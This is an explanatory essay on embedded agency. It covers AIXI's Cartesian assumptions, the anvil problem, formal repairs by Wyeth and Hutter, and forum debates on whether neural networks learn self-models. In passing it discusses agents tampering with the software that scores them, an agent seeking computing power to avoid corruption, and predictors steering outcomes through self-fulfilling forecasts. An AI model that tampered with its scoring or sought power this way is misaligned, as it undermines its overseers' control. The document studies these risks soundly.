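# Is Being Part of the World a Practical Problem for Trained Neural Agents?

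## What does it mean for an agent to be part of its environment, and what is in dispute?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings, decides what to do and does it, usually without a person approving each step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents as systems that "can act in the world with limited human oversight", and finds that they have become more capable and reliable over the past year but remain prone to basic errors. Every such program runs on a physical machine that draws power, heats up and stores the program's memory on a disk. That machine is part of the same world the program acts on, so a power cut can stop the agent, and the agent can stop itself by deleting the wrong file.

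An *embedded agent* is a physical part of the environment it reasons about and acts on, and the environment can change it. The classic mathematical theory of rational agents instead describes a *Cartesian* (or dualistic) *agent*, which stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed input and output channels. The term comes from René Descartes, who held that mind and body are distinct things that act on each other. No real machine is Cartesian, but researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about whether that matters in practice. Their disagreement has become harder to define now that most AI agents are neural networks, because the classic theory was not developed with neural networks in mind.

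### Observations, rewards and training

Textbooks on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by trial and error, describe a loop between an agent and its environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment then produces a new observation and a reward, which is a number that scores how well the agent is doing. For a warehouse robot, the observation might be a camera image, the action might be a command to the wheels, and the reward might be one point for each parcel that reaches the right shelf. The agent's *policy* is the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does. Learning means changing the policy so that the total reward over time goes up.

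By convention, anything the agent cannot change at will counts as part of its environment. This includes a robot's motors and camera and the calculation of its reward, even when all of these are inside the robot's casing. The boundary between agent and environment marks only the limit of the agent's control, so the agent may know a lot or a little about what lies beyond it.

A neural agent's policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers set the parameters by gradient descent. They choose a loss, which measures how far the network's output falls short of what they wanted. The training program then uses calculus to find which direction to move each parameter to reduce the loss, moves it a small step that way, and repeats this over a very large number of examples.

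Language models, the networks behind most current agents, are typically trained in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict each next fragment of text from the ones before it. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a piece of software, a grader scores the attempts, and gradient descent makes the choices that led to high scores more probable. No one gives the model a list of the worlds it might inhabit at either stage, and whatever it represents about the world or itself comes from the training.

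### AIXI and the anvil

AIXI does come with such a list, and much of the debate about embeddedness started there. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 as an ideal reinforcement learner, one with no limit on its computing power. Its hypotheses are all the computable environments, meaning every program that takes the agent's actions as input and returns percepts (an observation together with a reward). Shorter programs get more weight at the outset. Each extra bit of length halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's credibility. AIXI then follows whichever policy does best on average across the whole weighted collection. In notation close to that of Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the definition takes one line:

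$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\nu} w_{\nu} V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

Here ν (nu) ranges over the computable environments, w is the weight of each, π is a policy, and V is the average total reward the policy would collect in that environment. A policy in this sense specifies a response to every possible history, so the formula needs no separate term for learning. In effect, AIXI discards each program once the percepts contradict it and bases its actions on the rest.

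In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter called AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem (the quotation marks are his). He added that it is more a formal definition than an algorithm, since a computer could only approach its choices in the limit. The article also describes AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment, but Hutter meant only that the agent interacts with one. AIXI is the standard example of an agent that is not embedded in the stricter sense of being part of its environment.

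This follows from the definition, in which each environment ν is a function from actions to percepts and the policy π sits outside all of them. An environment can affect which percepts the agent receives, but it can't change how the agent responds to them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" whose policy is "not overwritten by anything that happens in the environment".

Rob Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), an imagined dialogue between a defender of AIXI and a critic, sets out the usual illustration. A robot running a computable approximation of AIXI holds an anvil above its own casing. A person in that position would reason that anvils crush heads, that people with crushed heads stop thinking, and that their own head is no exception. The robot can learn from experience that anvils crush cameras and that crushed cameras send no pictures, and it can predict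 that other machines will break. But none of its hypotheses includes the possibility that the object under the anvil is computing these very decisions and that the blow will corrupt them. Every hypothesis treats the next action as arriving from outside, by the same rule as before. It is unclear what the robot would expect instead. Bensinger guesses that if grit had sometimes clouded its lens, it might expect a smashed camera to give a clearer view.

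Bensinger goes further and writes that AIXI cannot conceive of its own death, which is probably too strong. A program on the list may stop producing output, and Wyeth and Hutter's mathematics allows histories that end at a finite time, so AIXI can give some weight to the possibility that its percepts will stop. It still cannot represent the less drastic case, in which the blow leaves the machine running with a damaged memory or a different rule for choosing.

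The defender in the dialogue proposes attaching a scanner that reads the states of the robot's transistors and feeds them to AIXI as data. AIXI would then learn its own hardware in detail. The critic replies that AIXI would predict the scanner's readings very well but would still assume that its future actions follow from an intact memory. No observation can revise that assumption, because AIXI's definition builds it into the form of its hypotheses.

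A second fix changes the agent's behaviour rather than its hypotheses. A human trainer presses a button to lower the reward a little whenever the robot starts to lift the anvil, and the robot learns to put it down. The critic grants that this may work for dangers that the trainer foresees and that come on gradually. It works less well for dangers the trainer has never thought of, or for a robot rescuing climbers from a cliff, where a single wrong motor command could make it fall. An agent can therefore learn to avoid anvils reliably without understanding what an anvil would do to it. This matters beyond AIXI because engineers shape neural agents largely by reward, so good behaviour alone will not settle what such agents understand.

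### Putting the learner inside the world

The project of removing the fault at its root is called naturalized induction. Bensinger's *Naturalized Induction* defines it as the problem of building an algorithm that learns accurately from data while treating itself, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world it is learning about. Such a learner would need what Bensinger calls bridge hypotheses, which are guesses about which physical events correspond to which of its own internal states. For example, it might guess that a particular patch of silicon carries the camera signal and that its percepts will cease if the patch melts. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s and which AIXI uses for prediction, instead has a single fixed bridge between world and learner, the input channel.

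Nobody has solved the problem, and part of the difficulty is stating it precisely. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, Soares (2015) describes what a precise statement would need. Solomonoff's version specifies a set of environments, a way to score predictions, and a weighting over the environments. If the learner is part of its environment, the set should contain only environments in which that learner exists, but there is no agreed definition of what it takes for an environment to contain a given algorithm. It is also unclear whether an agent that rearranges its surroundings to make them easier to predict should count as predicting better.

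Soares also shows that shrinking the ideal learner to a realistic size does not help. A smaller version that considers only programs that run for at most *t* steps per turn must itself run for more than *t* steps per turn to consider them all. A program that simulates a world containing the learner must run at least as long as the learner does, so the learner never considers it and assigns zero probability to its own existence.

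An agent's thinking can also have physical effects. In a game that Soares calls Heating Up, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It may take one, or it may do an enormous calculation to crack the box and take all ten. A thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. Two agents could make the same move and receive different rewards because one did more computation before moving. Hutter's framework cannot describe this, since its environments respond only to the agent's actions.

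Several of these examples involve an assumption that statisticians call *realizability*, which is that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner can represent. Many guarantees about ideal learners depend on it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that it can fail even when nothing threatens to damage the agent. If the environment contains a second agent that also runs AIXI, the environment is no longer computable in the sense the list of hypotheses requires, so the list doesn't include the true environment and the guarantees no longer apply.

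*Embedded Agency*, by the MIRI researchers Demski and Garrabrant (2019), gives the broadest account of the subject and is the source of its current name. It introduces two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside her game. She has no controller, and she is smaller than the world she has to model. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, so she can alter herself and other things can alter her. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, but there is no comparable theory of agents like Emmy.

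According to Demski and Garrabrant, an embedded agent lacks well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and has parts that resemble those of the environment. They stress that these four features are closely connected, and they base a research programme on them, which asks how such an agent could make decisions, model the world, trust its successors, and keep its own parts working toward its goals.

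Choosing is harder than it sounds, as their example shows. An agent that wants money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Alexei would compare two inputs to a function. Emmy's choice is part of the world she reasons about, so if she knows herself well enough, she may already know what she will choose. Suppose she is certain that she will take the five. To work out what the ten would have brought, she divides the probability of taking the ten and getting a given payoff by the probability of taking the ten. Both are zero, and 0/0 is undefined. Humans take the ten without difficulty, which suggests both that the theory is missing something and that a mind can work without it, so people on either side of the dispute could cite this fact.

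### Does the problem carry over to neural networks?

The agents discussed so far have hypotheses that someone wrote down. A neural network has no such list, so its design doesn't exclude the hypothesis that its own computation could stop. On the *artifact view*, the anvil problem is therefore limited to AIXI and its relatives, and a trained agent will learn whatever *self-model* it needs. A self-model is whatever lets an agent predict its own behaviour, its limits and its physical or computational situation. On the *obstacle view*, embeddedness causes real failures in trained agents, or will do so as they grow more capable, because training may give them too little reason or opportunity to learn about themselves.

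The two camps can misunderstand each other because "Cartesian" can describe either a training setup or an agent's beliefs. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) observes that researchers typically treat embeddedness as outside the scope of the problem. It proposes a formal alternative in which the environment's dynamics simulate the agent, which limits how much the agent can compute. This criticizes how researchers pose learning problems, but leaves open what a network trained on the usual problems comes to represent.

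An agent built on a language model can be separated from its environment by design and still have accurate beliefs about its place there. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes such agents as a learned core joined to an engineered runtime through a symbolic interface. The runtime, or *harness*, is the ordinary software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls, stores its memory and determines when it stops. The model receives and produces only text, much as Alexei has only a screen and controller. According to the paper, this split makes agents modular and easier to govern, but also creates bottlenecks and some brittleness. An agent that acts only through text may still predict correctly that deleting a particular folder will crash the program that runs it. Conversely, a robot that learned everything in the physical world may never have experienced the kind of damage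 that would teach it that it can break.

So a claim that a trained agent has a *Cartesian blind spot* needs fairly specific evidence about the agent. If an agent deletes its own folder because it doesn't know what the folder is for, that only shows ignorance about the folder. The mistake is Cartesian if the agent foresees that such a deletion would crash another program but systematically fails to foresee that it would crash the agent itself.

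The term "practical obstacle" is also ambiguous. It may mean that agents fail at tasks, as when a coding agent shuts down the process it is running in. It may mean that they behave unsafely, for instance by altering the software that scores them. Or it may mean that developers cannot predict or verify what an agent will do because they lack a sound theory of reasoners that are part of the world they reason about. An agent with an excellent self-model would seldom shut itself down by accident, but it would be better able to tamper with its own scoring than an agent with a poor one. Evidence that agents understand their situation therefore weakens the case that being part of the environment makes them fail at tasks, and may well strengthen the case that it makes them unsafe. Such evidence does little, by itself, to help developers predict what an agent will do after its next update.

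Demski and Garrabrant say more clearly than their critics sometimes acknowledge that their concern is with prediction and verification. They write that they do not imagine real systems causing trouble by being "bad at counterfactuals", and that in most cases they do not link a research problem directly to a specific failure. They worry that developers will build powerful systems while using the wrong basic concepts of what an agent is. A trained robot could step out from under the anvil without resolving this worry, and the worry is no reason to expect the robot to stand still.

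## How serious is the problem for the ideal agents it was first stated for?

If embeddedness is a problem with the formalism, it should be possible to prove it formally. For years, most researchers took it for granted that AIXI fails as an embedded agent. Wyeth and Hutter looked for a solid formal proof, found none, and tried to supply one. Their results were mixed, and related work suggests that fairly small changes to AIXI fix much of the problem, provided the agent has unlimited computing power.

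### Why AIXI is missing from its own list

Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that approximates the probability of each percept from below. Its estimates never fall, and they converge on the right number, though there may be no way to tell how close they are. Probabilities that can be approximated this way are called *lower semicomputable*. AIXI's overall prediction, the weighted average of all its hypotheses, is also lower semicomputable, so it is itself one of the hypotheses.

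AIXI's choices do not meet the standard for the list. To choose, AIXI has to compare what different actions would earn, and a calculation can only produce successive estimates of each. One action may have the higher estimate for a million steps of the calculation and then the lower one. If two actions are exactly tied, the higher estimate can keep switching between them forever. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that AIXI is not even *limit-computable*, which would require only a procedure whose guesses eventually settle, whether they rise or fall along the way. A version of AIXI that accepts any action within a small margin of the best is limit-computable, but it still does not meet the standard for the list.

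AIXI's hypotheses therefore do not include a world that contains AIXI, and rewriting them to describe agent and environment together would not by itself add one. This problem is separate from the anvil problem, and in one respect it is less worrying. Any real machine could only approximate AIXI, and the hypotheses do include programs that describe such a machine down to the last transistor, though the anvil problem would remain.

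### Learning from harmless damage

Hutter has long maintained that AIXI would avoid dropping an anvil on itself, much as people who believe in an immaterial soul do. Cole Wyeth disagreed until the two noticed that they were making different assumptions about what AIXI does after an action it would not have chosen.

AIXI's definition picks the policy that does best from the start. This fixes AIXI's behaviour after any history its own choices could produce, but leaves open what it does after other histories, which arise when someone interferes with the hardware. Suppose engineers put an electrode into the circuitry, and the robot's arm swings left when the calculation favoured right. The obvious way to extend the definition is for AIXI to take its past actions as given and carry on as well as it can. It would then not treat those actions as evidence about how the world works, so it would learn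 what swinging left leads to, but not that a current in its circuits can move the arm.

Wyeth's variant disregards the record of its actions. At each step it takes the percepts received so far and recalculates, from the beginning, what AIXI would have done:

$$a^*_t = \pi^{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_1 e_1 \ldots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1})$$

Here e stands for a percept and a* for a recalculated action. The agent then chooses its next action as if it had taken the recalculated ones all along. Its percepts must also include a view of its own body, such as a camera pointed at the arm. When the camera shows the arm going left and the recalculation gives right, the agent has to explain the mismatch as it would any other percept. In the best hypotheses, something between the choice and the arm goes wrong in a way that follows regular laws. These hypotheses are also fairly short, because the circuitry obeys the same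 physics as everything else, so a program that already describes that physics needs few extra bits to describe the interference.

An agent that has learned this much can predict what an anvil would do to it. If a small current spoils some of its actions, a crushing blow will probably spoil all of them, and perhaps leave it with zero reward forever. So the agent will avoid the anvil, even though it never represents its own decision-making as a physical process.

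A theorem supports part of this argument. Let f be the rule by which interference turns an intended action into an actual one, and let μ (mu) be the real environment. Let μ with a subscript f be an imaginary environment that accepts the intended action, garbles it by the same rule, and then responds as μ would. Then:

$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu^{f \circ \pi^{\text{off}}}(a'_{1:t}, e_{1:t}) = (\mu_f)^{\pi^{\text{AIXI}}}(a^*_{1:t}, e_{1:t})$$

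The left side is the probability that the variant, with its actions garbled, receives a given series of percepts in the real environment, summed over all the actions its body might actually have taken. The right side is the probability that an undamaged AIXI receives the same percepts in the imaginary environment. The two are equal because the variant's choices depend only on its percepts, so it makes no difference whether the garbling happens inside the agent or outside it. Since the percepts include the rewards, both agents have the same expected total reward. If f is computable, the imaginary environment is on AIXI's list, and AIXI can learn about it as it learns about any other.

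The rule f can depend on the whole history, so it also covers a blow that damages the machine's memory but leaves it running. Seen from outside, such damage amounts to a rule that makes the body depart from the intended actions from then on.

The theorem doesn't cover anvils, however, and the step from garbled actions to avoiding anvils is still an informal argument with some demanding conditions. Engineers have to tamper with the machine early, in ways it survives, before they give it powerful actuators, because an agent whose first experience of interference is the anvil learns too late. The argument also assumes that the machine calculates its intended actions almost perfectly. A real machine would approximate them, and if it later received more computing power, it might recalculate its past actions, find better choices, and attribute the difference to corruption. It might even conclude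 that acquiring computing power protects it from corruption. Wyeth suspects that this could happen under some approximation schemes but has not been able to prove it. It is also unclear whether the variant could learn that it is physical just by noticing that computers exist, or whether it would have to see its own performance suffer.

Wyeth has also answered several older objections. One is that AIXI would learn from physics that its computer fully explains its arm's movements, conclude that its choices have no effect, and start behaving erratically. Wyeth replies that each of AIXI's hypotheses receives its choices as input, so a hypothesis on which the arm does what AIXI chooses is very short, while one that derives the arm's movements from the circuitry is long. Hypotheses on which no choice matters also add the same amount to the value of every option, so they don't affect which option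 AIXI prefers. This reply seems right for AIXI as defined.

Wyeth's reply to an objection from Soares is weaker. Soares argued that an agent like AIXI could not bargain with someone able to read its source code, for the same reason that it cannot represent the Heating Up game. Wyeth answers that such situations almost never occur, that a person whose doctor was scanning their brain would do little better, and that designers could let an approximation of AIXI choose its trains of thought as well as its movements. He also finds the worry about heat far-fetched. Heat may be an odd example, but the amount of thinking an agent does also matters whenever it pays for computing time or works to a deadline. Wyeth concedes the point about self-improvement, because AIXI assumes that it will go on being AIXI, so the theory doesn't help explain an agent that rewrites itself.

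### Predicting actions along with percepts

A more direct repair is to stop treating actions specially. *Joint AIXI*, which Wyeth and Hutter analyse, uses Solomonoff induction to predict its whole history as one string of alternating actions and percepts. To choose an action, it predicts which percepts would probably follow each option. Its own actions count as evidence, because a hypothesis gains weight for predicting the last action just as it does for predicting the last percept.

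Researchers had generally presumed that this design fails. The agent's choices are still harder to compute than any hypothesis on its list, so none of the hypotheses generates the whole string, and the usual guarantees don't apply. Because they had no guarantee about the actions, Wyeth and Hutter assumed an adversary chose them and studied the worst case.

The negative result uses about the simplest environment possible, in which the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and the environment returns the same digit. For some sequence of actions, the joint predictor never fully learns this rule. Its confidence in the copied digit repeatedly drops away from certainty, and the probability it gives to the whole run of percepts falls to zero. AIXI's ordinary predictor includes the copying program among those it considers, so on the same actions its probability for the run never falls below a fixed positive number.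 The action sequence must be uncomputable, meaning no program could produce it.

The positive result depends on a technical change. Some programs on the list stall without producing another symbol, so the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than one. Wyeth and Hutter rescale them to add up to exactly one. The rescaled predictor then learns every deterministic environment on AIXI's list, whatever actions the adversary picks, as long as the interaction never ends:

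$$\hat{\xi}_U(e_t \mid a_1 e_1 \ldots a_{t-1} e_{t-1} a_t) \to 1$$

The probability the predictor gives to the percept that comes next approaches 1. The proof doesn't cover environments that involve chance. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to them but leave the question open, and they give no bound on how long the learning takes. They also describe a close variant of the joint predictor that avoids the negative result without rescaling. In this variant, a hypothesis gains weight only by predicting percepts well, not by predicting actions.

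Joint AIXI is presumed to fail, but this has been proven only for the adversary's sequence of actions. Its own policy may never produce that sequence, so we don't yet know how it would behave if it chose its own actions.

### Putting the agent back among its hypotheses

The adversary enters the analysis only because the agent's choices lie outside its hypotheses. A *reflective oracle* allows the hypotheses to include those choices. It is a mathematical device that programs can consult to find out whether the probability that a given program outputs 1 is greater than p, even if that program consults the same oracle. The oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly p. For example, suppose a program consults the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle answers by a fair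 coin flip, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the case where a random answer is allowed.

If the list of hypotheses includes programs with access to a reflective oracle, the best policy for that list can itself be one of those programs. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* for a class wide enough to contain every computable strategy. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so an ordinary computer could in principle approximate one with guesses that eventually settle. The result also applies to Self-AIXI, an agent proposed by Elliot Catt and colleagues in 2023. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy, predicts what it will do later, and picks the action that looks best given that prediction. Catt and colleagues had to assume that the agent's real policy was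 among the policies it considered, and Wyeth and colleagues construct a class for which this is true.

Self-AIXI still keeps its beliefs about itself apart from its beliefs about the world. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* do not. Their hypotheses are whole universes, each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The weighted average of these universes, written ρ (rho), has two parts:

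$$\rho(a_t \mid h) \quad \text{and} \quad \rho(e_t \mid h\,a_t)$$

Given the history h, the left-hand part predicts the agent's next action and serves as its self-model. The right-hand part predicts the percept that will follow. Both use the same weights, so the agent can learn about its surroundings from its own behaviour. For example, if it plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it can cooperate, although standard game theory recommends defecting, because it expects the copy to make the same choice.

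The central guarantee is that ρ's predictions of both actions and percepts will almost surely converge to the truth if ρ gives any positive weight to the true universe. This condition looks circular, since the true universe contains the agent, and the agent's choices depend on ρ. The paper meets the condition with reflective oracles and with a new oracle that answers questions about ρ itself. The new oracle stays closer to Solomonoff's method, but all agents that use it must start from the same prior, and they can plan only a finite number of steps ahead.

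Being part of the world does not in principle prevent an agent with unlimited computation from learning an accurate model of the world and of itself, but acting well is harder. The same paper constructs a case in which an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead never settles on the policy that is best by its own standards, even though the truth is among its hypotheses. The agent starts out believing that any departure from its habits will lead to disaster, so it never departs from them and never finds out that it is wrong. Ordinary AIXI can fall into the same trap, but self-prediction may make it worse, because the agent can treat departing from habit as itself evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

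Wyeth and Hutter consider the oracle-based version of AIXI an excellent and perhaps underrated approach. But they think it is seriously limited because the agent still has unbounded computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat its own improvement. In a more radical model from Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. This model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

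### What carries over to a finite network

The negative result about joint AIXI gives no reason to expect trouble in a trained network. The result depends on actions that no program could generate, whereas a network's actions come from a program, perhaps with some random sampling. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also notes that its agents resemble current language models, which predict the next piece of text whether it records an observation or an action. A network that has learned from records of agents predicting one another can return a prediction without an infinite regress, because it never explicitly simulates them.

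The guarantees don't carry over to trained networks either. They assume exact updating over an infinite list of hypotheses during one unbroken lifetime, while a network typically learns by gradient descent from batches of separate episodes. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a neural approximation will probably violate the condition that the true universe is among the hypotheses, and nobody knows whether the benefits would then fade gradually or disappear. The theory also requires all agents to consult the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for separate agents in the real world, and it doesn't explain how an agent could safely change its own decision procedure while keeping its goals. Demski and Garrabrant had in mind an agent smaller than its world, and none of these constructions shows how good a self-model such an agent could fit into limited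 space.

Wyeth notes that standard language model training does nothing in particular about embeddedness, yet many people expect it to lead to general intelligence. If engineers can work around the problem there, he argues, small patches may be enough for AIXI too. But the patch for AIXI works only because the agent can see its own actions and has experienced some harmless tampering. A network's training may include neither. If nothing interferes with the network's hardware during training, gradient descent has no mistakes about such interference to correct, and the network would have to infer its own vulnerability from what it has learned about other machines.

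## Could a network learn a model of itself without anyone designing it in?

The main arguments about whether a learner could discover that it is vulnerable come from two online discussions, in 2014 and 2019, before language models became agents. In *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger (2014) argued that a Cartesian agent cannot consider that a pill might erase its memories, although people easily imagine such pills. Bensinger concluded that designers would have to build in a different kind of hypothesis.

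A commenter called V_V doubted that the distinction was so fundamental. An intelligent agent looks for a model that explains what it observes and predicts how to reach its goals. V_V argued that if that model needs a part that represents the agent, a smart enough agent will learn that part, provided it can learn "without accidentally dropping an anvil on its head".

This is the simplest form of the artifact view, and it depends on three conditions. Knowing about itself has to improve the learner's predictions on the data it receives. The learner also has to recognize that what it knows about machines in general applies to the machine it runs on, and it has to survive the experiences it learns from.

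### Does the training data reward self-knowledge?

Gradient descent will build a self-model only if some of the training examples depend on what the learner is or does. John Maxwell doubted that many do. Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is an informal story about a powerful prediction machine whose forecasts might start to bring about the events they describe. Maxwell (2019) replied in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that such a machine would probably have no special notion of itself. He offered $100 to the first reader who could explain clearly how such a machine might go wrong.

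Maxwell pointed out that training data is rarely about the model being trained. If some of it were, the model would search it for patterns like any other data. The Predict-O-Matic might learn that the world contains a metal box that makes good forecasts, without connecting the box to its own calculations. He noted that people have brains but do not get neuroscience "for free" and have to learn it by observation. He suspected that a machine would need special code to recognize itself.

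A machine that tried to forecast the box's next forecast could also get stuck, because it would have to simulate the box, which would simulate another box, and so on. Maxwell thought this would waste computing power without being dangerous, and that a cruder model of the box would end the regress. Another commenter, Bunthut, added that a crude model could be exactly right. Suppose the machine models the box as always giving whichever self-fulfilling answer leads to the most paperclips. It can work out that answer without simulating the box in detail. Since the answer is self-fulfilling, it is also the correct forecast, so the machine gives it, which confirms the model. An agent much smaller than its world might therefore need only a small self-model, at least for predicting its own answers.

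Lukas Finnveden traced his disagreement with Maxwell to how the machine is trained. If engineers train it on a fixed archive of situations and outcomes, its forecasts can't change the outcomes that the training program checks them against. Finnveden agreed that a machine trained this way would end up "pretty dualistic". But if people act on the machine's forecasts of future events, and the training program scores it on what then happens, versions that account for their own influence will score better, so training will favour them. Maxwell answered that this sounded more like reinforcement learning than the design he had in mind. Finnveden replied that engineers could slip from the first kind of training into the second without noticing, if they assumed that forecasts only describe the world.

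Maxwell's premise was reasonable for most systems in 2019, but it fits current language models less well. The internet now has a lot of text about language models, and during reinforcement learning an agent reads its own earlier outputs as it works. Its training data therefore includes information about systems like itself, and researchers have since measured how much such models know about themselves. The data usually contains much less about the particular computer a model runs on, or about what happens when that computer fails.

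### Would a network reuse its own machinery?

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected to Maxwell on different grounds. He argued that if the training data contains enough information about the network that it has to model itself, it would store much of the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its predictions and once in its model of a machine that makes predictions. A network that used the same machinery for both would be simpler. Since machine learning favours simple solutions, Hubinger expected training to merge the two and the network to start treating the machine in its world model as itself.

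Maxwell compared this to expecting the file-compression program zip to compress its own source code unusually well because it "already knows about itself". Hubinger replied that the simplicity of the network matters, not that of the data. Engineers fix only the general architecture of a network such as GPT-2, an early language model, and training produces everything else about how the network makes predictions.

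Maxwell then suggested hiding some of a network's parameters and asking the network to fill them in from the rest. He expected it to do terribly. Hubinger accepted this but thought it was the wrong test, because a network could understand its own outputs without understanding its parameters. Maxwell granted that a network might easily predict its own outputs, but he did not think this would mean it recognized itself. Someone who sees similar staplers on two desks can expect them to work the same way without thinking they are the same stapler. The two never reached agreement.

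Hubinger's argument assumes that the data forces the network to model itself, so it doesn't address Maxwell's point about data. It also relies on a preference for simplicity, for which the evidence is indirect. During reinforcement learning, developers often penalize a language model for straying from a "base policy" that only predicts text. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, argued that this penalty can fail to prevent unwanted behaviour, partly because simple behaviours can incur little penalty, and found some support for this when they trained a language model. But a network can behave simply and still contain a lot of duplicated machinery, so the result is little evidence of whether networks merge their self-models with the rest of their machinery.

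Neither Hubinger nor Maxwell discussed damage, where reusing the same machinery could produce wrong predictions. Suppose a network has to predict what it would output after someone scrambled half its parameters. If it runs its own prediction machinery, it will predict what an intact network would output. A separate, cruder model of what happens to networks with scrambled parameters would be more accurate. A network could therefore predict its everyday behaviour very well and still make AIXI's mistake about damage. Hubinger's argument gives a reason to expect a network to learn to predict its own outputs, which is only part of what a self-model has to cover.

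### Is ignorance of oneself a safety advantage?

Maxwell regarded the machine's dualism as reassuring. He gave the example of a stock analyst who thinks that shares in a company called Acme will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, the analyst realizes that readers will sell their shares, the price will fall, and the column will turn out to be wrong. So the analyst looks for a column that will still be true after people have read it:

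$$w(c) = c$$

Here c is what the column predicts, and w(c) is what happens after the column is published. If several columns meet this condition, an analyst who chooses among them has some power over the market. Maxwell hoped that a predictor with no notion of itself would never start this search.

Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, showed that such a predictor can arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast without searching for one. In her model, a machine announces either A or B on each round. If it announces A, then A happens 99% of the time and B happens 1% of the time. If it announces B, then B always happens. The machine knows nothing of this influence. It assumes that the outcomes come from something like a biased coin, tries to learn the bias, and announces each outcome about as often as it expects that outcome to occur. If it announces B in a fraction f of the rounds, B will actually occur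 in a fraction

$$f' = f + 0.01\,(1 - f)$$

which is larger than f unless f is already 1. A machine that announces B half the time will see B in 50.5% of rounds, so it will raise its estimate, announce B more often, and see B more often still. Provided it did not rule out any possible bias at the start, it ends up announcing B every time.

Demski made a similar point about people. Someone who tends to do what the machine predicts becomes easier to predict, the machine learns the new pattern, and the person's behaviour becomes more regular still. Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes another route to self-fulfilling predictions. Operators keep asking the machine the same question, and it revises its answer each time to account for the previous one, until it happens on an answer that stays the same. None of these cases requires the machine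 to know that it is making the predictions. A machine's ignorance of itself is therefore weak protection against self-fulfilling predictions, and a system that makes them does not necessarily have a self-model.

In the earlier discussion, the commenter Adele_L had suggested that a Cartesian blind spot could act as a safeguard. An AI looking for more computing power might find a large supply nearby, fail to recognize it as its own hardware, and destroy itself by reprogramming it. Bensinger was reluctant to rely on this because he did not understand the mistakes of Cartesian agents well enough to predict them. Such an agent might, for example, tamper with its camera, believing that it was changing the world itself. The safeguard would also work only if the AI's first serious mistake harmed nothing but the AI.

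### Human dualists and the role of pain

Wyeth reports that V_V and Hutter both appealed to human experience. People have long believed in immaterial souls and have mostly got along fine. Edge's *Natural-Born Dualists* calls dualism "intuitively appealing" but "factually mistaken", and likens it to the common-sense idea that solid objects are solid all the way through. V_V added that people who profess to believe in souls still know that drugs, brain injuries and brain illnesses can change how a person thinks. On this account, people begin as dualists and correct themselves when they see enough evidence.

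People who believe in souls, however, are not dualists in AIXI's sense, because they can imagine a pill that wipes their memory, and AIXI lacks that hypothesis. Their success is therefore little evidence about AIXI, but it may be better evidence about neural networks, whose design doesn't rule the hypothesis out either.

The comparison also has to account for how people stayed alive while they were learning. Small children avoid fire because it hurts, not because they have a theory of how their brains depend on their bodies. People who cannot feel pain lack this protection. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on how slow and fast forms of learning work together, describes some who walk on broken legs or lose limbs to sores they never noticed. Partial insensitivity is dangerous too. Members of an Italian family, the Marsilis, feel pain only briefly and have accumulated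 broken bones and scars. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a different mutation, regularly burned or cut herself doing household chores and delayed treatment for a damaged hip until it was almost too late.

In the essay's most telling case, people knew about a danger and still did not avoid it. Paul Brand, a surgeon who treated leprosy, spent years developing gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and warned patients who had lost feeling. The patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When the developers added electric shocks, Brand saw patients switch off the device, do the dangerous thing, and switch it back on. According to the essay, pain protects people because they have to take it into account in their plans and cannot simply turn it off.

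Brand's patients knew that they had bodies, so they had no Cartesian blind spot. The device warned them when they were at risk of injury, but the warning didn't matter enough to them at the time. Human survival is therefore poor evidence that a learner will protect itself by building an accurate self-model, because pain may be much of the reason people survive. An agent that damages itself may likewise understand what will happen, so observers testing its self-model would have to ask it to predict the damage, as well as watch whether it avoids it.

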